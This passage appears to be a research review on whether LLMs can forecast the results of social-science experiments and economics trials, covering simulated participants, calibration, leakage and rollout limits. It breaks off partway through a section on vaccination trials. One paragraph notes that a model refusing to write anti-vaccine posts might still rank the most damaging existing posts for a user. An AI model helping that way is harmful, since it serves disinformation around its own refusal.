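Researchers can ask an LLM to estimate a study's result from a description, as forecasters on the prediction platform do. They can also have it answer the survey questions in the role of each participant, then analyse the answers as if people had given them. They call these imagined respondents simulated participants, or silicon samples. The main test of the method is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, a 2026 article in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer.

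### How the simulation works

In a survey experiment, researchers show some text, such as an argument or a news story, to a randomly chosen group of respondents. They then compare that group's answers with the answers of people who did not see it. Suppose a school district wants to know whether a message about tutoring would make parents more willing to sign their children up. To simulate the experiment, researchers would:

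1. Describe a parent in a sentence or two, such as a 39-year-old woman with a college degree and conservative views.
2. Give the LLM this description, the message and the survey question, and ask how she would answer on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. Repeat this for many other parents who together resemble the district's population, with the message for some and without it for others.
4. Average the answers in each group.
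5. Subtract one average from the other. If simulated parents average 61 with the message and 55 without it, the predicted effect is 6 points.

The predicted effect can be right even if the simulated answers are wrong. If real parents average 45 with the message and 39 without it, the simulation has overestimated their interest by 16 points in both groups, and the error cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other.

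A simulated parent can also answer both with and without the message, each time as if she had never seen the other version. This removes the chance differences between groups that make human experiments noisy. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses this method in its simulations.

### Results for 70 American experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had pre-registered all the experiments, publicly describing each one before its results were known. The main model was GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023 and now several generations old.

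GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Shao and colleagues reanalysed the released data and found a correlation of 0.81 across 156 comparisons that had a hypothesis. The 0.85 correlation quoted in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that used a slightly different set of effects.

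A model could do well on such a test by repeating published results from its training data, so Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analyzed the studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high. The training data presumably included similar experiments, but the human experts GPT-4 might replace had also read about such experiments.

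This check is harder with newer models because the 70 experiments are now public and may be in their training data. Shao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, about a published experiment on climate attitudes. It recognised the study in all 20 attempts but did not reproduce the central survey figure, so a model can recognise a study without being able to reproduce its details. GPT-4's age is therefore an advantage for this test, but its results don't show how well current models would do.

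Ashokkumar and colleagues also got high correlations from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, making the results easier to check. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study, points out that companies can change or retire their own models without notice. The working paper's public demonstration already ran on a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, so an official who tried it was not using the model the researchers had mainly tested.

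### A good order with the wrong sizes

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. A high correlation is compatible with errors of that size because it measures whether larger predictions go with larger results, whatever the scale. Suppose the district has four messages for parents:

| Message | Real effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
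| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 8 |

The correlation between the predicted and actual effects is 1, and the district would correctly send message D. But the predictions have a mean squared error of 7.5, the same as if the district had predicted no effect for every message. If a message has to add 3.5 points to be worth sending, only D qualifies, but three of the four predictions are above 3.5.

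GPT-4's real predictions were close to this example. Shao and colleagues found that their mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. When they multiplied each study's predictions by a single factor, estimated from the other studies in the archive, the error was 66% lower than that of always predicting zero. Like any uniform correction, this did not change the order of the predictions within each study.

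However, one correction factor may not suit every kind of message or model. If a model overestimates some effects more than others, their order can still be wrong. Newer models may not overestimate effects at all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no overestimation in Shao and colleagues' main tests and greatly underestimated one other effect. Halving its predictions would have made that underestimate worse.

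Expressing effects in standard deviations can introduce another distortion. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, a study of simulations of specific individuals, lists overly large effects and too little variation between participants' answers as known faults of simulated participants. If real parents' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gain of 6 points is 0.30 SD. If the simulated parents' answers have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same gain looks like 0.60 SD unless researchers divide by the real parents' standard deviation.

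*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared people with simulations of those same people, based on interviews and surveys, in five experiments. The simulated effects were again too large, but their correlation with the real effects was 0.92. With only five experiments, whose real effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90 SD, a high correlation mostly requires distinguishing very large effects from very small ones. In one experiment, the people showed no significant effect, but simulations based only on demographic details showed a significant increase and simulations based on survey answers showed a significant decrease.

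Inflated predictions can also distort the ranking when the district averages them with human forecasts. Bickley reports that the combination was more accurate than either source alone in the *Nature* study. But if a model doubles every effect, a plain average gives it twice the influence on the ranking that the district intended. Suppose the model predicts 8 points for one message and 4 for another, while a group of experts predicts 2 and 5. A plain average puts the first message ahead, 5.0 to 4.5. If the district halves the model's predictions before averaging, the second message leads, 3.5 to 3.0.

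### Choosing among many interventions

Like the human forecasts on the platform, GPT-4's predictions could correlate well with results across experiments without correctly ranking the options within any one of them. Suppose two messages about tutoring have real effects of 1 and 2 points, and two messages about a less familiar subject have effects of 9 and 10. A model that predicts 2 and 1 for the first pair and 10 and 9 for the second ranks both pairs in the wrong order, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.97 with the real effects.

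Megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions on the same outcome, come closer to the choice an official faces. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive, which contains 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results than in the main archive, but comparably to the pooled forecasts of experts.

Lower correlations were to be expected, because interventions aimed at one outcome may differ little in their effects, so that sampling noise accounts for more of the differences in the results. If the noise varies as much as the true effects, even a forecaster who knows every true effect will reach a correlation of only 0.71. Noise lowers the scores of experts and language models alike, so comparing the two is more informative than the drop in correlation from one archive to the other.

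Ashokkumar and colleagues also used their archives to assess forecasts as a way to select interventions, alongside two other uses, pilot testing and finding effects that need replication. They conclude that LLMs can augment experiments. How much a district would gain by selecting on forecasts depends on the correlation within its own list of options. Suppose it has ten messages whose true effects average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and it sends the one with the highest forecast. If forecasts and effects are normally distributed, the expected results are:

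| Correlation between forecasts and true effects | Pairs in the right order | Average true effect of the chosen message (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 |

Even a weak forecast is useful here. At a correlation of 0.4, the forecasts often put a pair of messages in the wrong order, but picking the message with the highest forecast still gains the district an average of 0.6 points over picking at random, which is 40% of the gain from perfect knowledge. The district could do better by using the forecasts to cut the list from ten messages to three and then testing those three on real parents.

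The same ability could help someone who wants to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such content might still help someone pick the most damaging posts from an existing collection.

The type of experiment is a bigger limitation for choosing social programmes. Respondents in a survey experiment read something and answer questions. An LLM can read the same text, but it cannot go through a term of tutoring. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* notes that the 2024 version of the study found low correlations for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. Other researchers have since tried simulated participants on two field trials of vaccination.

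The 2024 version also had low correlations between predicted and actual differences in effects across demographic groups. A model can predict the average effect in every group fairly well and still fail at this. Suppose a message adds 6 points among parents with degrees and 4 among the rest, and the model predicts 5 for both. Both predictions are close, but the model misses the 2-point difference entirely. A district that wants to reweight a trial's results for its own population needs those differences, so simulated participants may be least useful for the step where local knowledge matters most. Bickley adds that accuracy in the published study was broadly good across groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

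### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Officials will usually turn to a simulation when they have no trial to check it against, though they may have an ordinary survey. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether officials should trust a simulation because it reproduces the survey answers.

The tutoring example shows the reason for doubt. Real parents average 45 with the message and 39 without it, so the real effect is 6. A simulation that gives 42 for both groups is only 3 points off in each, but it predicts no effect. The earlier simulation, with averages of 61 and 55, was 16 points off in each group but got the effect exactly right.

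Li and Ji used a climate experiment that had randomly assigned 59,508 participants in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to none. They had three LLMs simulate each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and behaviour in a task that people could complete to have trees planted. For comparison, they fitted two standard regression models to the human data.

The LLMs predicted individual participants' answers almost as well as the regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so a simulation that reproduced a country's answers well was hardly more likely to get the treatment effects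 there right.

Choosing a prompt by how realistic its answers were could make the estimated effects less accurate. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers, which showed each model six real answers from similar people, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for behaviour rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which had the models work from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions, reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but someone choosing prompts by realism would not have consistently picked it.

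The simulations did worst on behaviour, which is usually what a policy is meant to change. Among the human participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the task was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers it was 0.39, rising to 0.75 with the prompt about values. The models seem to have predicted people's behaviour largely from their expected attitudes. When Li and Ji rewrote interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted behaviour followed no consistent pattern.

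The regressions had an advantage over the language models because they had learned from human answers in the same experiment. An official considering an untried policy would not have such answers. Li and Ji also used small, cheap models and studied only climate attitudes and behaviour. But the low correlation between realism and accuracy does not depend on the regressions, and Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further international experiments either.

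Li and Ji's objection applies to anyone who checks only whether the answers look realistic. It is weaker against the *Nature* study, because Ashokkumar and colleagues compared predicted effects with measured effects. Li and Ji also accept using simulations to screen candidate designs by the direction and order of their effects, as long as studies with people follow.

### How much a match proves

Shao and colleagues raise a problem that does concern comparisons of effects. Many interventions have almost no effect, so a simulation can match those results by ignoring the intervention. Before crediting the simulation with a match, they ask whether a forecast of zero effect would have matched too.

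In the *Nature* archive, a prediction counted as a match if the data showed, with the usual statistical confidence, that it was within 0.20 SD of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 comparisons. Predicting no effect for every comparison did better, matching 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 matched.

A forecast of zero failed on all of the remaining 84 comparisons, which makes them more revealing. GPT-4 matched 16. A simulation with the same amount of noise but no response to the treatments would have matched between one and two. This is good evidence that GPT-4's predictions reflected the content of the texts, and it supports the *Nature* study's main claim. However, 16 out of 84 is a low rate for anyone who needs to know the size of an effect. Correcting the scale raised the number of matches to 22.

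A test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows that a single match between simulated and real participants can mean little. In a survey experiment with 4,003 Americans, researchers told some respondents that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed people's intentions to speak up about climate change, with an effect of 0.007 standard deviations (SD). Sonnet's simulated participants showed an effect of 0.028 SD, which counts as a match. Two other models also matched, even though their small effects were in the opposite direction.

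The message did change people's beliefs about other Americans, by 0.351 SD. Sonnet's simulated participants changed theirs by only 0.065 SD, less than a fifth as much. Someone who checked only the intentions would have judged the simulation accurate, then badly underestimated the message's effect on beliefs.

The same caution applies to success rates from other collections. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 psychology experiments and reports that the model replicated 76% of the main effects. According to Shao and colleagues, the published version also found significant simulated effects in many cases where the original experiment had none. A funder who relied on such simulations would support too many interventions that have no effect.

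### Simulated and real participants together

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers probably the best defence of simulated participants against these objections. It compares simulated participants to the volunteers whom researchers recruit cheaply online. These volunteers do not represent the population, so their answers can be misleading about public opinion, but experiments on them often find treatment effects similar to those found in representative samples. A biased simulation might likewise be informative about treatment effects.

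GPT-4o simulated the participants of three foreign-policy experiments. One examined whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, and another whether they reject a proposal because an adversary made it. When participants decided alone, the simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in all three experiments. When they deliberated in groups or advised a leader, the directions matched in five of six comparisons.

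This is modest support, because random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time, and the model could have learned such well-known biases from textbooks. Predicting the direction of an effect is also easier than ranking several effective options.

Zhu and colleagues also tried adding the simulated answers to a small human sample. The underlying method, called prediction-powered inference, uses real participants to measure the model's error and then removes it. In its simplest form:

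corrected effect = predicted effect in the population + (measured effect − predicted effect) in the human sample

If the model predicts that the tutoring message will add 12 points across the district, a pilot with real parents can be used to correct that estimate. If the model predicts a gain of 11 points in the pilot and the measured gain is 5, the corrected estimate for the district is 12 + (5 − 11), or 6 points. This method corrects for the model's exaggeration without assuming that the model doubles every effect. It makes the estimate more precise only if the model's answers contain real information about how people respond, and it sometimes helped in Zhu and colleagues' tests. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also describes simulated participants as unreliable substitutes for people and focuses on ways to combine model predictions with human data.

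*Study planning is better served by Monte Carlo simulation than AI-generated participants* argues that researchers should not use simulated participants to decide how many people a study needs. In a Monte Carlo simulation, researchers choose the size of the effect themselves and can see how the plan changes if they assume 2 points instead of 4. With an LLM, the assumptions about people are hidden in the model. This argument is strong when the size of an effect matters, but weaker when researchers only want to choose which three of ten messages to test.

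The district could use a short survey of parents to correct a model's prediction about a message. To correct a prediction about tutoring itself, it would first have to tutor some pupils and compare them with others.

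## Frontier models forecasting economics trials from their pre-registrations

Simulated participants cannot go through some programmes, such as tutoring. For these, researchers can ask a model to forecast the effect from a description of the whole study. The model can draw on whatever it has learned about similar programmes, the setting and the people involved.

Early results were hard to trust. Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, trained GPT-3.5 on food-policy studies. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 79% of held-out studies, but in only 55% of 12 unpublished experiments. Always guessing the most common direction would have scored 50% on those 12. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from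 well-known economics papers, but the model's training data may have covered those experiments. Vivalt set a harder test by asking for the size of each effect and using only results that came out after the models' training data ended.

### From study plan to forecast

The study plans came from two public registries, one run by the American Economic Association and the other by the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials. Researchers file a pre-registration there, and some add a longer pre-analysis plan that lists the outcomes and planned calculations. Vivalt looked for registered studies whose results first became public in 2026. The studies include trials of an AI mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone, online buddies for job seekers and rewards for taking HIV medication. All are randomized except two studies of American policies, one on school phone bans and one on barring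 the use of food benefits to buy sugary drinks.

LLMs wrote questions from the plans without seeing the papers. Each question named a treatment, an outcome, a group of people and a unit. The forecasting models were then given the plan and the questions, and gave a mean forecast and several percentiles for each question. They could not search the web or run code.

Most questions never got an answer. The version of 20 November 2026 starts from 14,103 questions and ends with 1,459, from 36 papers. The October version, which started from 9,922, gives the losses at each step:

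- 1,866 questions had a matching result in the finished paper.
- 889 of those came with enough information to express the effect in standard deviations.
- 673 of those passed two further checks, that the question and the result concerned the same thing and that nobody had made the findings public too early.

Plans list far more outcomes, subgroups and dates than papers report. If researchers tend to leave out null results, the remaining questions will contain too many successes. Vivalt thinks the predominance of RCTs may limit this bias, but she says her findings apply only to outcomes that researchers reported in a usable form.

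She averages the squared errors within each paper and then across papers, so a paper with 300 questions counts as much as a paper with one. Otherwise two papers would dominate the average. A study of newspaper subscriptions during Brazil's 2022 election supplies 319 of the 862 questions in the newest sample, and a study of whether American nursing homes respond differently to applicants of different races supplies 275.

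### How large the errors were

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a knowledge cutoff at the end of April 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on papers released from May onwards. That left 862 questions from 21 papers. Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD, its mean absolute error 0.098 SD and its mean squared error 0.021. She gave the same questions to five older models and calculated two simple benchmarks.

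| Forecaster | Training or knowledge cutoff | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | – | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | 0.040 |

Astra's MSE was a little under 50% lower than that of always predicting zero, and about 40% lower than that of predicting the mean of the other papers. The second benchmark has an unfair advantage because it uses results that nobody had when the forecasts were due, but even GPT-5.1 beat it.

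When Vivalt grouped questions by the size of the forecast, the average result in each group was fairly close to that group's average forecast. The newer models therefore needed no general correction for exaggeration, unlike GPT-4 in the survey experiments or the human forecasters DellaVigna and Vivalt studied.

The errors are still large compared with the differences officials care about. For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 20%, one standard deviation (SD) is 40 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 SD is about 2 points. The average government nudge raised take-up by only 1.4 points. The same error is as large as the 0.05 SD gap between tutoring and breakfast.

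Some of Astra's error comes from sampling noise in the trials, not from its forecasts. In the October version, Vivalt estimated that this noise accounted for about 19% of Astra's MSE among papers that reported standard errors.

Asking the same model again would not reduce the remaining error. In October, forecasts from identical requests had an average correlation of 0.97, and Astra's typically differed by about 0.01 SD. Unlike thirty economists, thirty runs of one model make nearly the same mistake. No alternative prompt improved accuracy across models.

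It is less clear that newer models forecast better. In the October version, Fable 5 had a lower MSE than Opus 4.8 on papers released since February (0.026 against 0.034), and Vivalt saw signs that accuracy rose with general capability. In the larger November sample, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 tie at 0.032. Astra's lead of 0.002 over models released before it, on 21 papers, could easily be luck.

### Whether the models already knew the answers

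A correct forecast is weak evidence of forecasting ability if the result was in the model's training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes questions settled before a model's training cutoff, where it may recall the outcome, from questions settled afterwards, where it has to reason. Telling a model to ignore what it learned about later events does not solve this problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) explains that a model may leave those events out of its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them.

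Vivalt therefore relied on dates, but dates are not fully reliable. *OracleProto* (2026) warns that a model may contain information from after its developer's stated cutoff. Economists also discuss their results long before they release a paper, and Vivalt's searches found results in seminar abstracts, a conference abstract, presentation slides and an earlier programme report. In the November version she dropped every paper with a possible early disclosure, even a partial one. She dropped one study of child-protection investigations because an author had described findings on one of its outcomes in the media, although the author did not mention the experiment and may have meant a different one.

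She also had an LLM search for papers where a large share of the forecasts were exactly or almost exactly right, and she recalculated the results leaving out each paper in turn. She argues that errors on most papers are so small that one or two leaked papers could hardly change the average. Even if Astra had known the results of two of the 21 papers and made no error on them, its MSE on the other 19 would be about 0.024, still well below the benchmarks.

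The older models provide even better evidence against leakage. Opus 4.6 had an MSE of 0.023, although its training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before any of these 21 papers came out. If Astra's accuracy came from leaked results, Opus 4.6 should have done much worse.

Information can also leak through the plan itself, because researchers may revise a registration after a study has begun. The nursing-home plan included pilot results, with racial differences of 11, 15 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. The plan for a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, reported how much pupils had used it, and Vivalt removed those figures before asking for forecasts. She then repeated the analysis without the papers whose plans contained such information.

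| Papers left out | Papers | Questions | Astra | Mean of other papers | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 862 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Plans with pilot findings | 18 | 251 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| Those, plus plans with removed study data or made-up example results | 16 | 235 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The models' and benchmarks' errors both rise as papers drop out, but Astra's MSE stays at about half that of predicting zero. Vivalt agrees that forecasts filed before the results existed would make the test more credible, and she and others are working on this.

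### A looser comparison with meta-analysis

An official without an AI system might predict a programme's effect by averaging the results of earlier trials of it. Vivalt tested this method on her 2020 collection of evaluations, predicting each study's result from the others on the same programme and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's.

Much of that gap comes from differences between the samples. The older collection covers development programmes, whose measured effects were larger, which allows larger errors. The newer one includes many experiments with information and surveys, which tend to have smaller effects. When Vivalt scaled the older effects down to the typical size of the newer ones, the MSE of meta-analysis fell to 0.035, and the difference from Astra was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116).

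Scaling does not change how meta-analysis compares with a forecast of zero on its own studies. Her figures imply that meta-analysis did about 12% better than zero on those studies, while Astra did 47% better than zero on the new papers. This suggests that Astra extracted more from a study plan than meta-analysis extracted from a handful of similar studies. But the meta-analysis used only the type of programme and the outcome, while Astra had details of who would receive what, where, for how long and from whom.

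A researcher could add such details to a meta-analysis too. Vivalt calculates that, after the rescaling, the details would have to explain about 40% of the variance in true effects for the meta-analysis to match Astra. The best single characteristic in her older data explained about 10% in the median group. Nobody has yet had both methods forecast the same new trial of a programme that already has ten trials, which is the comparison an official would most like to see.

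### Knowing which forecasts to doubt

The models also gave a 10th and a 90th percentile for each effect, which make an 80% interval. In the October version, the reported result fell within this interval between 80.5% and 82.3% of the time for five of the six models, and 72.7% of the time for GPT-5.1.

That is unusually good for language models. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time on rough estimation questions. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about world events, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the right answer 79.1% of the time.

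The difference may come from the questions. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. Scale is less of a problem for treatment effects, since most are a small fraction of a standard deviation. A model can use this pattern to get the coverage right without any information about a particular study. If 80% of all effects lie between −0.05 and 0.25 SD, a forecaster who gives that interval every time will be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help distinguish one programme from another.

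The more useful finding is that wider intervals generally went with larger errors, which Vivalt showed by sorting the questions into five groups by interval width. Qin and Andriushchenko found the same tendency in models whose intervals were too narrow overall. A district could use this to decide what to test. If the interval is narrow for breakfast and wide for tutoring, the district would learn more from a tutoring pilot. Vivalt similarly suggests that researchers might put more effort into topics where the forecasts are uncertain.

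### What the test says about ranking

The width of an interval can also change which programme looks best. Suppose a model gives these forecasts:

| | Mean forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 0.10 SD | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Tutoring | 0.08 SD | −0.10 to 0.30 |

A district that has to choose one programme for all its pupils next year would pick breakfast because it has the higher mean. A funder choosing what to pilot might pick tutoring, because it could turn out much better and the funder can drop it if it doesn't.

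Vivalt ranked all the questions by the mean forecast and again by the 90th percentile, and compared the top tenth of each list. Between 21% and 40% of the selections changed, depending on the model. She notes that this comparison ignores differences in cost and values a one-standard-deviation change equally for every outcome.

This shows that the two rules pick different things, but not that either picks well, because the exercise compares forecasts with other forecasts rather than with results. The lists also draw on the whole sample, which mixes effects on loneliness, tax appeals, mathematics scores and racial discrimination. Two papers supply more than two thirds of the questions in the May sample. Officials do not choose among such unrelated effects. They want to know which of several policies will do most for one goal, and the exercise does not test that.

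The overall errors give a rough estimate of how often Astra's forecasts rank two results correctly. If the forecasts are unbiased and everything is normally distributed, an MSE 40% below that of predicting the average implies a correlation of about 0.63 between forecasts and results, which would put about 72% of random pairs in the right order. But random pairs are easy to order, since they often combine a large effect on one outcome with a tiny effect on another.

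Close choices are harder to rank. If tutoring has an effect of 0.15 SD and breakfast 0.10, and the errors in the two forecasts are independent, Astra would rank tutoring first about 60% of the time with errors as large as its MSE implies. A few very bad misses account for much of the MSE, so Astra should do better on a typical pair, and errors in line with its median error would give about 67%. The chance is higher still if the two forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction, which is likely for programmes in the same schools. These figures are close to the 65% that single experts achieved in Otis's study of policy pairs and well below the 82% for groups of ten, though not all of his pairs were this close.

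Some of Vivalt's studies compare several treatments on the same people. One, for example, either trained novices to think through problems or gave them an LLM. Checking whether the models rank such treatments correctly, as Otis did with the economists, would be a better test for policy choice than the top-tenth exercise, and Vivalt already has the data to do it.

### Surprises, documentation and rollouts

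Half of Astra's errors were smaller than 0.053 SD. Normally distributed errors with that median size would give an MSE of about 0.006, but the actual MSE was 0.021. Large errors therefore account for most of the MSE, and Vivalt traces them to a few papers with unusual results. She says that leaving out any single paper changes little, and that the forecasts would look even more accurate without the outliers.

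That is a fair defence of the average, but it is less reassuring to a funder, who cannot exclude the surprises in advance. Funders most want to find programmes that do far better than anyone expected, and ministries most need to avoid those that unexpectedly do harm.

The models predicted some large effects well. Four papers released in January 2026, which appear only in the longer sample, include a trial of supervised Khan Academy lessons in India and an experiment on how people answer financial questions by smartphone. Vivalt's averages imply that GPT-5.5 had an MSE of about 0.03 on these four papers, compared with about 0.34 for always predicting zero. Large, foreseeable effects make a model look very good against a forecast of zero, but officials have little need for a model to predict them.

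Well-documented studies may also be the easiest to forecast, as Vivalt acknowledges. Among the studies in the economists' registry, forecasts had smaller errors for those with longer plans, whether or not they had a separate analysis plan. She sees an opportunity for researchers to get better forecasts by writing fuller descriptions. An official could likewise describe the pupils, the tutors, the number of sessions and the test before asking for a forecast. But the extra words may not be what helps, because longer plans may come from larger and more careful studies, whose results contain less noise.

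A harder problem for policy is that the models were predicting what a study would report, and a later rollout may go differently. In Kenya, even a perfect forecast of the charity's result would have been badly wrong for the ministry's schools. Even if effects didn't shrink on average at scale, the models' intervals would be too narrow for rollouts. Suppose a model's errors in predicting trial results have a standard deviation of 0.10 SD, and the differences between rollout and trial effects are independent of those errors and have the same standard deviation. An interval that contains 80% of trial results would then contain only about 64% of rollout effects.

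This is an untested question more than a flaw in the method. A plan can describe a policy run by a ministry as easily as one run by a charity, and a few studies in the sample concern policies already running at scale, such as the phone bans, the drink restrictions and a nationwide scheme that rewards households for using less electricity at peak times. There are too few of these studies to judge the forecasts on them alone. Vivalt sets a more modest standard, asking only that the forecasts improve on human ones where there is no RCT.

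### Parity with top human forecasters

No people answered these 862 questions, so it is hard to say whether the AI forecasts beat human ones. The nearest evidence comes from ForecastBench, a running contest that compares AI systems' forecasts of events with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

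The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them, a method it admits becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. It adds that AI systems may be copying market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment has a conflict of interest because it provides human forecasts to clients, but its objections are reasonable.

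A newer contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, with a different group of professionals, also found little difference between professionals and bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. But four of the professionals individually did better than every bot.

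Treatment effects differ from these questions because there is no market price for, say, the effect of tutoring, so Vivalt's models could not have looked one up and copied it. Her models also lacked the tools used by the best ForecastBench entries, which search for current information and combine several models. Such tools might improve forecasts of policy effects, but they would make it harder to keep published results out of a test.

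Skill at predicting events may not carry over to predicting a policy's effects. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Conditional questions can also mislead because two events, such as an election result and a recession, may share a cause. This is mostly not a problem when forecasting a randomized trial, because random assignment makes the two groups alike, but it may be one when an official asks what will happen "if we adopt tutoring". Districts often adopt tutoring because their scores are falling, so a model could correctly predict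 low scores in those districts without having learned anything about what tutoring does.

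## Vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden: learning the pilot and missing the effect

Vivalt's test averaged errors over many studies, but an official usually has to decide about one policy in one place. The official could run a small pilot there, train a model of local people's behaviour on the results, and use it to predict what the full programme would achieve. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tried this on two completed trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination.

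### The two trials and how the models prepared

The Swedish trial is the one that Otis's economists also forecast. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) recruited 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 from an online panel. They offered one group 200 kronor (about $24) to get a first dose within 30 days. Three other groups each got a different nudge instead: a quiz about the vaccines, a request to write down arguments for vaccination, or a request to list four people who would benefit. Another group got no reminders, while everyone else, including the control group, got two. The payment raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6%, and no nudge had a significant effect.

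*Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* (Duch, Asiedu and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned villages in six rural districts of Ghana to one of four short videos. One was a placebo and one gave a standard health message. The other two offered cash for getting vaccinated within six weeks, 20 cedis (about $3) in one and 60 cedis (about $10) in the other. District health offices could confirm the vaccination status of 3,075 people in 234 villages, about half of those who had seen a video.

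Batistoni and colleagues divided each trial into three samples, keeping villages whole in Ghana:

- The pilot sample (20%) served only to train models.
- The labelled sample (20%) supplied real outcomes to combine with the models' predictions.
- The held-out sample (60%) stayed hidden from the models and served to check their forecasts.

The models worked as simulated participants, much as in the survey experiments, but gave a probability that each person would get vaccinated. Four open-weight models, two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3, made forecasts after four kinds of preparation:

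1. None, using the model as its developer released it.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen data set, on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys.
3. Fine-tuning on the pilot.
4. Fine-tuning on the other studies and then on the pilot.

GPT-4o took part only as released.

### Forecasts without a pilot

Models without data from the pilot mispredicted vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 72 in Ghana. Such errors can cancel out when researchers subtract one group's rate from another's, but here they mostly did not. In the held-out sample, the Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points, while the four models trained on other studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

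None of the five released models ranked the payment, which was the best option, above all three nudges. GPT-4o, for example, predicted 4.2 points for the payment but 5.7 for listing people who would benefit.

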